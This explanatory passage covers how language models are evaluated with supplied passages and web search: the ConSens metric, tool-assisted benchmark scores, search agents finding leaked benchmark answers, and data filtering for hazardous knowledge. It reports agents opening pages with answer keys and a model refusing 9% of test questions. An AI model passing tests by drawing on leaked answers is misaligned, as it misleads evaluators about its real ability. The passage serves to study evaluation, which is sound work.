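In their example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the response calls him a biochemist and computational biologist. Without a passage, the average perplexity of "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist" is about 3,978. Supplying a sentence about his work on protein design lowers it to 186, which gives a score of 0.91. Supplying a sentence that describes David Baker as a footballer raises it to about 98,600, for a score of about −0.9.

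ConSens did well in three tests:

- **Answers written with or without a passage.** A randomly chosen answer that ChatGPT wrote with the passage would outscore one it wrote without the passage 92% of the time.
- **Passages with the key sentences removed.** The average score for the same answers fell from 0.95 to 0.27 when two sentences were missing from a biomedical abstract.
- **Three retrieved documents.** Removing the document behind the question lowered the score more than removing either of the others in 89% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

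These results show that ConSens can detect whether a passage supports a response, but they don't show that the model used the passage to write it. Vankov and colleagues calculate the probabilities with a separate small model, Llama 3.2 1B, whichever model wrote the response. If a larger model recalls an obscure fact that the passage also states, the small model will assign the answer a much higher probability with the passage than without it, and the score will be high. If the small model already assigns the answer a high probability without the passage, the score may be low even though the larger model copied the answer from the passage.

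ConSens also doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so a model that repeats a false passage will score well. The scale isn't linear, so a score twice as high doesn't mean that the passage had twice the effect. ConSens is most useful for checking whether an answer follows the supplied text when the evaluator has no answer key.

### Scores with and without tools

Developers of leading models often report one benchmark score with tools, such as web search, and one without. *Humanity's Last Exam*, another page of the online summary of Anthropic's report, gives both scores for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model scored 56.8% on the exam's 2,500 questions without tools and 64.7% with them, a net gain of 7.9 points.

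Some of that gain could come from more accurate calculation or longer work on each problem, rather than from text found on the web. The tools also let the model run code, and the set-up condensed its working notes as they grew, so that it could process up to 3 million tokens.

Even the score without tools depends on the set-up. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* cites Anthropic's score of 59.0% without tools for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 53% in an outside test, where it refused 9% of the questions. If the testers counted refusals as failures, the model got about 58% of the remaining questions right, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

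Search is a looser form of open-book testing because the evaluator no longer decides what the model reads. Two models given the same question may open different pages, and the same model may find different pages a month later. If search adds little to the score, the model may have written poor queries, misread good pages, or answered from memory without searching. Giving every model the same saved pages can help separate these explanations.

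### When a search finds the answer key

A model that searches the web may also find the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems that search the web repeatedly before answering. It distinguishes search results that point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

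Researchers tested Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions, with search off and with search on. A language model judged whether the pages the system opened gave away the answer. The shares in the last column come from the study's question counts.

| Benchmark | Search off (%) | Search on (%) | Gain | Questions with a leaked answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | +14.9 | 24.3 |
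| MMLU (medical subjects) | 92.0 | 94.9 | +2.9 | 7.7 |
| Medbullets | 73.2 | 76.2 | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | +2.3 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4 | 24.8 | +9.4 | 2.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | +12.2 | 0.9 |

Leaked answers had a strong effect when the system found them. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions that many websites copy, its accuracy rose from 19% just before it found the answer to 79% on the next step. (The first figure is partly low because a step with no answer yet counted as wrong.)

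The leaks can't explain most of the largest gains. On MedXpertQA, they could account for at most 0.9 of the 12.2 points. Leaving out every MedMCQA question with a leaked answer lowers the score with search to about 85%, still well above the 72.5% without search. On the other three medical sets, where search added 2 to 3 points, leaks could account for the whole gain. The true leak rates may be somewhat higher, since the automatic check found only 83% of the leaks that people identified on Medbullets.

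Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%. This figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the system scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the questions for which its searches returned no benchmark-related web addresses. Those questions may be easier or harder than the rest. The system found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so detected leaks could have added at most 2 points.

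A high rate of leaks doesn't always inflate a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it already scored 97% without search, so the leaks could add little, and it scored 99% with search.

What counts as a leak also depends on the purpose of the test. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources, found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the research articles it searches. An open-book test of PubMedQA would supply those articles' abstracts deliberately. Finding them undermines the test only if the evaluator wants to know whether the system can work out the answer from other evidence.

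Anthropic's developers blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam and had Claude Opus 4.6 check every transcript for answers taken from such sources. They marked confirmed cases wrong. This prevents leaked answers from raising the score, but it can also make the model appear to lose a question it would have answered correctly without the leak. Blocking is unlikely to catch everything, because exam questions also circulate on homework sites and forums. Wang and colleagues recommend having all systems search the same closed collection of documents, which restores some of the control an evaluator has in an ordinary open-book test.

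### Safety testing

Some developers remove material on dangerous subjects from the training text so that a model will not learn it. A low closed-book score on those subjects is evidence that the removal worked, but the model may still be able to use the same information when someone supplies it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that its filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it through further training, yet could still use such information when it was in the prompt. Filtering can still reduce risk, since a user must first find the information elsewhere. Developers assessing safety therefore have to consider which documents and search tools the model will have in use, and they need safeguards on those as well as on the training text.
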